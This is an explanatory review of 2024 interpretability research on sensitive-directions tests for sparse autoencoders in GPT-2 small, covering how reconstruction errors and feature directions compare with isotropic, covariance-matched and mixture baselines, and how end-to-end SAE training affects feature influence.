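# The sensitive-directions baseline for judging sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2

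## How perturbation tests of sparse autoencoders began, March to July 2024

In a sensitive-directions test, a researcher takes the vector of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer, moves it a known distance along a chosen direction, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much the output changes. During 2024, interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, applied these tests to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that break a language model's internal vectors into parts that people can often recognise as concepts. A direction counts as sensitive only by comparison with some ordinary direction, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that earlier tests had used unfair directions for this comparison. With the directions they proposed instead, the errors of SAEs no longer looked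 unusually damaging, and the features of some SAEs no longer did better than chance.

The tests examine whether a language model uses the directions that an SAE finds. An SAE may find a direction that responds to the names of presidents, and a person who reads the examples can label it with some confidence, but the model may not use that direction. In a note in *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, raised the worry that features can mean something to humans without being the abstractions that the model computes with.

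### What the tests move and what they measure

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 small, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each position has a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of the model's twelve layers takes that vector as input and adds its own result to it. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Changing an activation changes the input to every later layer.

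How concepts sit in such a vector is a matter of theory. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in this activation, and $b$ is a constant offset. For any token, most of the strengths are zero. The model can have many more features than 768 because directions that are nearly at right angles interfere with each other only a little. Researchers call this superposition. The hypothesis may not hold for everything in a model. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) see evidence for many linear features but regard the claim that all features are directions as more speculative.

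An SAE is an attempt to recover the $d_i$ from data. Anthropic's notes give a standard version. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is one SAE feature direction, the SAE's estimate of some $d_i$. Training minimises

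$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. The average number of features active on a token is the SAE's L0, and the weight λ controls it. In one set of Anthropic runs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 82 to about 9, while the normalised squared error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. What the SAE fails to rebuild, the vector from $x$ to $\hat{x}$, is its reconstruction error. Nothing in this loss refers to the language model's output, so a low loss cannot by itself tell anyone whether later layers use the directions.

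To find out, a researcher replaces the original or base activation with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ has length one and α is the perturbation length, and compares the new next-token probabilities $Q$ with the old ones $P$. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when nothing has changed. A toy case has an activation of two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Moving $x$ by 0.5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.3, 4.4). Suppose the probabilities become 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11; the KL divergence is then about 0.001. Moving $x$ equally far along (0.8, −0.6) gives (3.4, 3.7). If the probabilities are now 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the KL divergence is about 0.18, and this toy model is far more sensitive to (0.8, −0.6) than to (0.6, 0.8).

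### Reconstruction errors against random noise

The SAE loss treats all points at a given distance from an activation as equally good reconstructions of it. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (March 2024), Wes Gurnee tested whether they are equally good for the language model. He used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had released for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one per layer, each with about 25,000 features (32 per dimension of the stream). On 2 million tokens (16,000 sequences of 128), he took one layer at a time, replaced the activation at every position with the SAE's reconstruction, and recorded the KL divergence. He then repeated this with a random point at the same distance from the activation, chosen isotropically, so that every direction in the 768-dimensional space was equally likely.

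The SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random points at the same distance, depending on the layer, so the damage did not depend on distance alone. Gurnee also tried SAEs that other researchers had trained on the output of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between token positions, and found a ratio of only 0.9 to 1.7. He had expected a smaller gap, since replacing one layer's attention output is much milder than replacing the residual stream, which carries the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

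SAE reconstructions tend to be too short because the sparsity penalty pushes feature strengths down, and this was one possible cause of the damage. But when Gurnee shortened the original activations to the length of the reconstructions while keeping their direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions back to full length did not help, so the damage came from the direction of the error.

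Another possibility was that SAE errors at neighbouring positions resemble each other and add up, whereas independent noise partly cancels. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation of only token 32 and measured the effect at that token and the next 16, averaging over 16,000 contexts. All the KL values fell, but the SAE reconstruction's KL was still more than twice that of random noise at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 in the last layer.

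Results for individual tokens varied widely around the averages. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random points at the same distance from the layer 6 activation as the SAE reconstruction, and compared the damage they did with the damage from the reconstruction. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many did far more. He found no obvious pattern in which tokens had the worst reconstructions. The gap between reconstruction and random damage did not correlate with how rare a token was, though a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others.

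Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they looked systematic. SAE reconstructions consistently changed the model's output more than random points at the same distance from the original activation. This suggested that reducing reconstruction loss further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model. He proposed that SAE evaluations report the KL divergence caused by the reconstruction alongside that caused by random noise of the same size, and that closing the gap was a good target for new training methods.

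Gurnee was much less sure about the cause. Some concepts may need many features at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. GPT-2 small's position information occupies about 20 dimensions, so recording a token's position accurately would take some 20 active features, and the layer 6 SAE averages only about 50 per token. He also suggested that isotropic noise might simply be the wrong comparison. Suppose that activations lie mostly in 500 dimensions of a 1,000-dimensional space and that the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. Half of the squared length of isotropic noise would fall in those other 500 dimensions. An SAE learns its directions from real activations, so its errors would fall mainly in the first 500. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, this difference alone would make SAE errors increase it about twice as much as noise of the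 same size, which is already close to the bottom of the range that Gurnee measured.

One commenter on the post read the result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. The commenter argued that if later layers filter out small disturbances, they will remove most random noise, because it changes every feature only a little. If an SAE had the right directions but slightly wrong strengths, its error would be concentrated in a few features and would not be filtered out. Gurnee found the argument sensible but thought the full explanation must be more complicated, since the argument implies that the SAE reconstruction should always be among the most harmful points, and in the 500-sample check it often was not.

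### Ablating and doubling features

Lindsey's April 2024 note tested the features themselves, using an SAE applied to the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he took a sample of tokens on which it was active and multiplied the feature's strength by 0 (ablation) or 2 (doubling). He then ran the rest of the model on the changed activation and measured the average rise in loss, or how much worse the model became at predicting the true next token. Ablation subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation and doubling adds it, so the two perturbations have equal length and opposite directions.

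As a control, Lindsey perturbed activations by the same amount in random directions. The features had more influence than chance would predict, and he concluded that SAE feature directions are "high-leverage 'levers'" on the model's output. But he wrote that the control was arguably weak, because activations probably do not vary equally in all directions, and an SAE that learns to reconstruct them will probably concentrate its features in the dimensions that matter more. Gurnee's 500-dimension example illustrates the same concern. Lindsey added a stronger baseline and several more structured perturbations, all matched in size to the ablations, and still regarded the results as preliminary. Anthropic asked readers to treat everything in the collection like early findings that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

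According to Giglemiani and colleagues' summary of the findings, ablating a feature hurt the model much more than doubling it, and dampening a feature changed the output almost as much as removing it. Ablation and doubling move an activation along the same line, so their different effects are hard to explain by simply assuming that each direction has a fixed importance to the model. Removing part of what an activation already contains seems to be a different kind of intervention from adding to it.

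Lindsey measured loss, while Gurnee mainly used KL divergence. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If a perturbation leaves that probability at 30% but rearranges all the others, the loss stays the same, while the KL divergence may be large. Gurnee preferred KL divergence for this reason. A commenter on his post replied that some changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that an SAE need not explain. Gurnee partly agreed, but thought KL divergence handled this reasonably well because it gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability.

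### Activation plateaus and error correction

Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, a July 2024 post by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, started from a prediction about what a real feature direction should do. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worried that an SAE might find a feature only because a concept is frequent in the training text, and he wanted evidence for features that did not depend on a dataset in this way. The post was partly a research proposal, and Heimersheim and Mendel asked readers to point out mistakes and trivial explanations.

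The prediction came from theory about superposition. If a later layer reads the strength of feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $d_i$ (leaving out the constant offset), it gets

$$d_i \cdot x \approx f_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other active features. It is not zero, because more than 768 directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. Over many layers this noise could build up until it overwhelms the computation. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues constructed networks that avoid this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). Their "error correction" layers let a network of width $d$ emulate a sparse logical circuit of width $d^{1.5}$, up to logarithmic factors, through any polynomial number of steps. Heimersheim and Mendel reasoned that a real language model in superposition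 should also have some way of suppressing small errors, perhaps a threshold below which a reading has no effect.

Some rough arithmetic shows what follows from this. A perturbation of length α in an isotropic random direction changes the reading of a typical feature by about $\alpha/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036α. A perturbation along a feature's own direction changes that feature's reading by the full α. If the threshold were 1, the single-feature perturbation would cross it at a length of 1, and the random one would not do so for a typical feature until a length of about 28. A perturbation spread evenly over 200 features would fall in between, at about 14. (With thousands of features a few will cross early by luck, so these figures are only for orientation.)

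Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that a real activation has a plateau around it, a region in which small perturbations barely change the output. They also predicted that the plateau ends sooner in the direction of a feature than in a random direction.

They tested both on GPT-2 small with ten-token inputs, perturbing the residual stream at the last token as it enters layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). For most of their random vectors, they drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance they had measured in real activations, instead of using isotropic noise. These cov-random activations vary most along the same directions as real activations.

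The plateau test kept the type of perturbation the same and changed the starting point. When the perturbation started from a real activation, the KL divergence hardly changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees, but from a cov-random activation it started to rise almost at once. Matching the mean and covariance of real activations is therefore not enough to reproduce the plateau.

The sensitivity test always started from a real activation and varied the direction of the perturbation. Heimersheim and Mendel wanted to avoid relying on SAEs, so in place of a feature direction they used the direction from the base activation towards another real activation, taken from unrelated text. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, subtracting one activation from another cancels the offset $b$ and leaves a weighted sum of feature directions, probably a couple of hundred of them. They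 compared this direction with the direction towards a cov-random activation. The output changed earlier on the way to a real activation, both along a straight line and along a path that kept the vector's length constant. The distance or angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though the histograms overlapped more than Heimersheim had expected from the individual curves.

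Heimersheim also tested mixtures of three directions, one towards a real activation and two towards cov-random activations. The pure real direction appeared to be more sensitive than the mixtures near it. If that held generally, researchers might find features by searching for peaks in sensitivity, without training an SAE. But the test covered only two of the many ways to move away from a direction in 768 dimensions, and by Heimersheim's reasoning a direction made of many features should not be a peak along every one of those ways.

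The error-correction theory predicted these results, but so do simpler explanations. A commenter pointed out that a model must give similar answers to similar inputs to perform well, so its output should be stable around any real activation. And if the model reads information along particular directions, random noise will be nearly at right angles to all of them and will have little effect. Neither explanation requires superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether superposition was present. He thought good performance was a reason to expect stability but did not explain how the model achieves it. When he had perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random directions disappeared. The effect therefore needs several layers of processing, and he still thought some kind of threshold or correction along the way was likely.

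*Activation plateaus* (2025), a later study of the larger model GPT-2 Large, supports that part of his reply. It moved gradually from one real activation to another and found that plateaus become flatter, and the jumps between them sharper, with each additional layer. Holding the output of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token position separately) constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. This locates the mechanism in the MLP blocks but leaves open whether they produce plateaus to clean up interference between features or as a by-product of something else.

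### What counts as a random direction

Gurnee and Lindsey both found that a direction from an SAE changes the model's output more than noise does. This counted against SAEs in Gurnee's case, where the direction was an SAE's error, and in their favor in Lindsey's, where it was a feature. If isotropic noise is unusually harmless, both effects look larger than they should. Gurnee's errors would then be less pathological than he thought, and Lindsey's features would have less influence on the output than the comparison suggested.

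By July, Heimersheim and Mendel had plotted isotropic noise next to their covariance-matched version and rejected it as a baseline because the model was so much less sensitive to it. Their own choice still did not settle what a fair random direction would be for an SAE error or an SAE feature, because, as Lee and Heimersheim pointed out in September, a direction from the base activation towards any other point subtracts the base activation itself.

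## The improved baseline and the second look at reconstruction errors, autumn 2024

To improve the baseline, Lee and Heimersheim built the comparison direction from activations unrelated to the one being perturbed. Daniel Lee (2024) ran the experiments with advice from Heimersheim and published them as a forum post in September, and the paper followed in October. They presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024, in a workshop on attributing models' behaviour, and it also appeared in a second NeurIPS workshop, on scientific methods for understanding neural networks.

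They perturbed GPT-2 small's residual stream at the input to layer 6, counting from zero. They chose that layer because *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had focused on it, and they wanted to test that paper's SAEs too. They used about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens, the same length as in Gurnee's test. They perturbed every position at once, unlike in the July experiments.

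For each kind of direction $d$, Lee raised the perturbation length α from 0 to 101, which exceeds the mean distance of 81.59 between two real activations at this layer. The main measure was the KL divergence averaged over all 2 million tokens, on the assumption that functionally important directions change the output more on average. Lee also measured how far the perturbation moved the activation leaving the last layer. This distance is more predictable than KL divergence because it grows in proportion to α when α is small. Repeating the main baseline comparison on 15 million tokens gave the same result.

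Averages hide the shape of the individual curves, including how long each plateau lasts. Lee looked at some of these curves and found that the new baselines still generally beat isotropic noise, though less clearly than in the averages.

### Five directions

The study compared five kinds of direction, each rescaled to length one.

| Direction | Vector before rescaling | Subtracts the base activation? |
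|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | a random vector that favours no direction | no |
| Cov-random difference | $x^{\text{cov}} - x^{\text{base}}$ | yes |
| Real difference | $x^{\text{real}} - x^{\text{base}}$ | yes |
| Cov-random mixture | $x_1^{\text{cov}} - x_2^{\text{cov}}$ | no |
| Real mixture | $x_1^{\text{real}} - x_2^{\text{real}}$ | no |

Here $x^{\text{base}}$ is the base activation, $x^{\text{cov}}$ is a cov-random activation and $x^{\text{real}}$ is an activation from elsewhere in the 2 million tokens. The July experiments had used the two difference directions, but the two mixtures were new.

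To see what is wrong with a difference direction, write $D$ for the distance from the base activation to the target. A step of length α then gives

$$x^{\text{base}} + \alpha d = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{D}\right) x^{\text{base}} + \frac{\alpha}{D}\, x^{\text{target}}$$

With $D = 81.59$ and a step of 50, the result is 39% of the base activation plus 61% of the target. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the step adds the target's features and also reduces every feature the model had computed for this token to 39% of its strength, unless the target contains that feature too.

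How much of the activation's length along its own direction disappears depends on the angle between the two vectors. If they are equally long and the cosine of the angle is $c$, the difference direction has a component of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

along the base activation. As an illustration, assume $c = 0$. Two vectors at right angles and 81.59 apart are each about 57.7 long, the component is −0.71, and a step of 50 removes about 35.4, or 61% of the base activation. With $c = 0.5$ the same step would remove about 31%. (Both cosines are assumed numbers, not measurements from the study.)

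A mixture direction has no built-in tendency to point against the base activation. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ reverses the direction, and both orders are equally likely, so on average it removes none of the base activation, though any single mixture may add or remove a little. SAE feature directions have no such built-in tendency either, so mixtures are a fairer baseline for them.

Subtracting the base activation cannot do much harm by itself. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee shortened activations without changing their direction and found almost no KL divergence. The likely reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. Braun and colleagues point out that this can undo most, but not all, of a change in length, because later layers still add outputs of their usual size to the shortened vector.

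But as the activation loses length, whatever the step adds turns it further. With the same assumed numbers, a step of 50 along the difference direction turns the activation by about 58 degrees, while a step of 50 at right angles to the base activation turns it by about 41. For a step of 20, the angles are nearly equal, at 18 and 19 degrees. If the model responds mainly to the angle, the unfairness of difference directions should come mostly from the longer steps. Lee and Heimersheim do not make this geometric argument. They connect the effect to Lindsey's finding that ablating a feature does more damage than doubling it, since a difference direction also removes something that was there.

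### What the mixtures showed

Difference directions changed the output more than mixtures did, for both real and cov-random activations. Lee found the same ordering when he perturbed layer 2, although the gap was minimal when he measured the distance moved at the last layer. Cov-random mixtures changed the output more than isotropic noise did, which is consistent with the concern that Gurnee and Lindsey both raised about their own baselines.

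In the fourth comparison, real differences had more effect than cov-random differences, as in July. Surprisingly, though, real mixtures and cov-random mixtures scored almost the same. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the July result was probably due in part to the subtracted base activation.

Heimersheim added a note to the July post saying that he was now "less confident" in its sensitive-directions results, and that baseline effects might explain much of the gap between real and random directions. The note does not address the plateau experiment.

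Both of the July directions subtract the base activation, but the subtraction could still have produced the July gap if they subtract different amounts. In the formula above, a step of 50 towards a target 80 away removes 62.5% of the base activation, while the same step towards a target 100 away removes 50%. If real activations tend to lie closer to the base than cov-random ones, the real direction would look more sensitive for that reason alone. Lee and Heimersheim report the mean distance only for real activations, so this remains a guess.

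If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a real mixture, like the July direction towards a real activation, combines a fairly small number of features, while a cov-random mixture has no reason to be sparse. On Heimersheim and Mendel's error-correction account, the real mixture should therefore have changed the output sooner, but the average KL divergence showed little sign of that. Lee suggests in his post that negative features may be the reason. A mixture subtracts the features of its second activation, which can push them below zero, and he did not expect a negative amount of a feature to have much meaning in the model.

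### Why the two mixtures may tie

There may also be a simpler reason, which Lee and Heimersheim do not give. Suppose activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, the matrix that describes how much they vary along each direction and how those variations are correlated. The difference between two independent draws has mean zero, because μ cancels, and covariance 2Σ. This holds for both real and cov-random activations, since cov-random activations are constructed to have the same μ and Σ as real ones.

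For a small step the KL divergence is roughly quadratic:

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, d^{\top} F d$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's output is around this particular activation. Now average over many mixture directions. If all the vectors have about the same length before rescaling, the result is

$$\overline{D_{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

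Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This average depends on the draws only through Σ, so it is the same whether they are real or artificial, and whether or not they are sparse in features.

A two-dimensional example shows how the formula distinguishes mixtures from isotropic noise. Let activations have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let the model's sensitivities be 4 and 1. On average, a mixture has 90% of its squared length along the first axis, so the coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$ is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. Isotropic noise has half along each axis on average, so its coefficient is 2.5. The mixture's coefficient is larger because the model is more sensitive along the axis where activations vary more.

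If this is right, the tie at short steps is little evidence for or against sparse features. It would have appeared even in a model that used them exactly as the theory describes, as long as the steps were short enough for the quadratic formula to hold. A threshold effect should appear at longer steps, where the formula fails, and the study included steps that long. So the covariance argument probably explains only part of the tie.

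It also depends on the assumption about equal lengths, which can fail badly in GPT-2. The first token of a sequence gets an enormous activation, with a length of around 3,000 at layer 6 according to Braun and colleagues. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on the covariance at that layer's output. The leading direction held 96.66% of the variance with first tokens included, and 3.89% after they excluded first tokens and refitted.

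Lee and Heimersheim do not say whether they included first tokens in their covariance. If they did, nearly every cov-random mixture would have pointed almost along that single direction, because a normal distribution spreads the variation across all its draws, whereas in real text it comes from one token in 128. Most real mixtures are differences between two ordinary tokens, so they would have pointed elsewhere. A near-tie would then have been unlikely, so first tokens probably did not dominate the covariance. Anyone repeating the test on another model would need to check this.

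The same outlier direction shows that variance can be a poor measure of importance. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from another text, at every position after the first. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the highest variance. Covariance-matched noise can therefore have much of its length in directions that barely affect the model's output, which was also the problem with isotropic noise.

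### Gurnee's test again

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison across the layers of GPT-2 small, using the same SAEs. They added points at the same distance along a cov-random mixture and along a real mixture. At layer 6 they also tried several other SAEs with different L0 values.

As Gurnee had originally found, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than isotropic noise did. However, their average KL divergence was generally close to that of the mixtures. At layer 6, it was nearly equal to that of the cov-random mixture for SAEs across the range of L0, but the results at other layers varied considerably.

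The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that SAE errors are "no longer pathologically high compared to the improved baseline", without mentioning layers, and the conclusion repeats it. The section that reports the experiment says only that correcting for isotropy "mitigates" the problem and that questions remain about the layers. Lee's September post had noted the variation across layers in its opening summary and left the cause open, listing the mixture baseline, the SAEs and some peculiarity of certain layers as possibilities. The more careful wording is better supported. Much of the gap Gurnee found came from his choice of noise, but the evidence that this explains the whole gap is good for layer 6 and weaker for other layers.

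The tie with the mixtures in the rerun supports the claim that SAE errors are not unusually harmful, but not the claim that SAEs are faithful to the model. On average, an SAE's error does about as much damage as an arbitrary disturbance of the same size with roughly the shape of real activations. If SAEs kept what the model needs and dropped what it doesn't, their errors should do less damage than that.

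The rerun also compared averages, so it does not show whether the long tail of very bad cases that Gurnee found has gone. Two sets of results can have matching averages even if one of them still has that tail.

### Does an SAE error also subtract the base activation?

The argument for mixtures assumes that SAE errors, like SAE feature directions, do not necessarily contain the base activation. This is plausible for feature directions but doubtful for errors, because an error is by definition the reconstruction minus the base activation.

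Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) provide the most relevant evidence in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured how much of an SAE's error they could predict linearly, by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using public SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE.

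Part of this is shrinkage, since the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. But the cosine between the map's prediction and the activation was about 0.5, and it would have been close to 1 if the map had captured only shrinkage. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned. Such an error removes features present in the activation, which a mixture direction does not do systematically.

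They cite Gurnee's finding without testing it, and write that the effect disappears when the baseline is the difference between two random activations. This claim is again stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's layer-by-layer account. They did run a related experiment on Gemma 2 9B, adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so neither looked especially harmful.

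In GPT-2 small, the length of an SAE's reconstructions can be used to estimate how strongly its error points against the base activation. At layer 6, one of Braun and colleagues' SAEs, trained in the ordinary way, returned vectors that were on average 0.92 times the original length, excluding first tokens. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, as it would be for a least-squares projection, the error direction has a component of about −0.39 along the base activation. This is roughly halfway between the average of zero for a mixture and the −0.71 for the difference direction in the earlier illustration.

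This probably matters less than it sounds. An error of that size turns the activation by about 23 degrees, and a step of the same length at right angles to the base activation would turn it by about 21. In his post, Gurnee tested not only noise at the same distance but also random vectors with the same cosine to the base activation as the SAE reconstruction. In one version they also had the reconstruction's length, which gives them exactly the same component along the base activation. The random vectors did about as much damage as his ordinary isotropic noise, and far less than the reconstructions.

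So pointing partly against the base activation does not by itself explain an SAE error's effect. Given Lindsey's ablation results, which features the error removes may still matter. Gurnee's control matched the component along the base activation but filled in the rest of the vector with isotropic noise. Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures have the right covariance but do not match that component. Neither study tested a perturbation with both properties, which would more closely match an SAE error.

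## What the study found about sparsity and end-to-end training

Lee and Heimersheim also used the mixtures to test SAE features. They compared ordinary SAEs with a newer kind that Braun and colleagues designed to find the features a model relies on. The newer kind's features were no more influential, although Lee and Heimersheim had expected them to be.

### Training an SAE on the model's output

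A local SAE learns only to rebuild the activation at its own layer. Braun and colleagues argued that it therefore devotes some of its limited dictionary to patterns that no later layer uses, because leaving out any pattern that varies a lot causes a large reconstruction error. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, they found a cluster of 593 local SAE features pointing partly away from the outlier direction. That direction barely affects the output after the first token. An end-to-end SAE had only two features in the same region.

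End-to-end training replaces the activation with the SAE's output, runs the remaining layers with the model's weights frozen, and compares the predictions:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $y$ is the original set of next-token probabilities, $\hat{y}$ is the set with the SAE in place, and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss requires $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$, so the SAE could reach the right predictions by a route through the later layers that the model does not normally take. To discourage this, the e2e+ds variant ("ds" stands for downstream) adds a penalty for errors at every later layer, though not at the SAE's own layer $l$:

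$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at that layer with the SAE in place, and β is another weight.

Both end-to-end variants, e2e and e2e+ds, preserved the model's performance with fewer active features per token (L0) than local SAEs. At layer 6, a local SAE with an L0 of 42.8 raised the model's loss by 0.228. An e2e SAE with an L0 of 39.7 raised it by 0.099, and an e2e+ds SAE with an L0 of 36.8 raised it by 0.124. A local SAE needed an L0 of 69.4 to do as well as an e2e SAE with an L0 of 27.5.

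End-to-end training optimizes the whole reconstruction to preserve the model's predictions, without optimizing any single feature direction to change them. So when fewer features are needed to preserve the same predictions, a push along each one won't necessarily change the output more. The expectation was that it would, because each feature should matter more.

### Pushing along feature directions

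For the feature test, Lee picked a random SAE feature that was alive (it activated on some text) but inactive in the current sequence. He then moved the layer 6 activation along that feature's decoder direction. This adds a new feature to the activation, whereas Lindsey's ablation and doubling changed features that were already active.

On average, the features of every SAE changed the output more than isotropic noise did. The features of some SAEs also had more effect than cov-random mixtures, but those of others had less. In all three types of SAE, features had larger effects when L0 was lower, and Daniel Lee wrote in his forum post that features already active in the context generally followed the same pattern. The comparison with isotropic noise, the weaker baseline, therefore supports Lindsey's description of features as "levers", but the comparison with cov-random mixtures does not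 support it for some SAEs.

The mixture may be hard to beat for a reason the study does not discuss. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a difference between two real activations contains features in proportion to how often and how strongly they occur in text, and the cov-random version has the same covariance. A random draw from an SAE's dictionary is as likely to pick a feature for one rare phrase as one for something that appears in every paragraph. So even a perfectly correct dictionary might do worse than the mixture on average if it has many rare features.

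The error-correction account predicts instead that a step along one true feature should change the output sooner than a step spread over hundreds of them. If an SAE's features change the output no sooner than a mixture does, it is hard to believe both that this account is right and that the SAE has found true features.

For a closer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim chose SAEs of similar sparsity, with an L0 of 30.9 for the local SAE, 27.5 for e2e and 31.4 for e2e+ds. The e2e features had the least effect. Local features had more effect than e2e+ds features at short perturbation lengths, but the difference shrank at longer lengths.

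The study cautioned that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. Matching on performance would probably favour end-to-end SAEs and narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot. The local SAE that performs as well as the end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 27.5 has an L0 of 69.4, and by the study's L0 result its features should be weaker than those of the local SAE with an L0 of 30.9.

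### Why sparser SAEs might have stronger features

One possible explanation, which favors sparse SAEs, is that raising the sparsity penalty mostly eliminates unimportant features, so a feature drawn at random from those that remain is more influential. In Braun and colleagues' runs at layer 6, raising the penalty on a local SAE cut its L0 from 69.4 to 42.8 and its number of live features from about 26,000 to 21,000.

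Daniel Lee suggested another possible explanation in the post, which the paper leaves out. Low-L0 SAE directions may simply align more with the directions in which activations vary most. Since mixtures beat isotropic noise, high-variance directions probably have an advantage whether or not they are features. Comparing each feature with random directions of equal variance would test this, but the study didn't include that control.

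Low L0 could also produce that alignment by distorting the features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from known features so that they could check what an SAE had learned. One case had five features, with two active on average and one correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they lowered its L0 to 1.8, its directions for the other four features each included a component of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

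Training favours this mixing. In a larger example with a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restricted SAEs to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE, with its mixed features, had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features.

Mixing of this kind raises the variance along a direction. If two features are at right angles and their strengths have equal variance $v$ and correlation ρ, activations have variance $v$ along either feature but $v(1+\rho)$ along the direction halfway between them. With ρ = 0.5, the mixed direction has 1.5 times the variance of either feature. With ρ = −0.5, the direction found by subtracting one feature from the other has the same increase. So an SAE with too low an L0 could have directions that are less pure and more influential.

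Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not measure how the change in output varies with L0, so this remains a conjecture about GPT-2. They found that SAEs for two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, were best at detecting known concepts at an L0 of around 200, and they think most SAEs in use are too sparse. The best L0 for GPT-2 small may be quite different.

More generally, a larger output effect does not show that a direction is a truer feature. In the short-step formula given earlier, the effect of a direction $d$ depends on $d^{\top} F d$. Suppose this equals 1 for each of two real features, A and B, and the two change the predictions in similar ways, so that the cross term in $F$ is 0.5. The direction halfway between them then scores 1.5, higher than either feature. The leading eigenvector of $F$ has the highest possible score, but it need not be a feature. A real feature may also score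 low if later layers use it only in combination with another one.

### Following the error past the reconstruction

Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the direction of each SAE's reconstruction error, continuing well past the reconstruction. For local SAEs, the average curves stayed close to the curve for the cov-random mixture, and lower L0 gave a stronger effect. The curves for both end-to-end types stayed low until the perturbation length reached about 50, then rose sharply.

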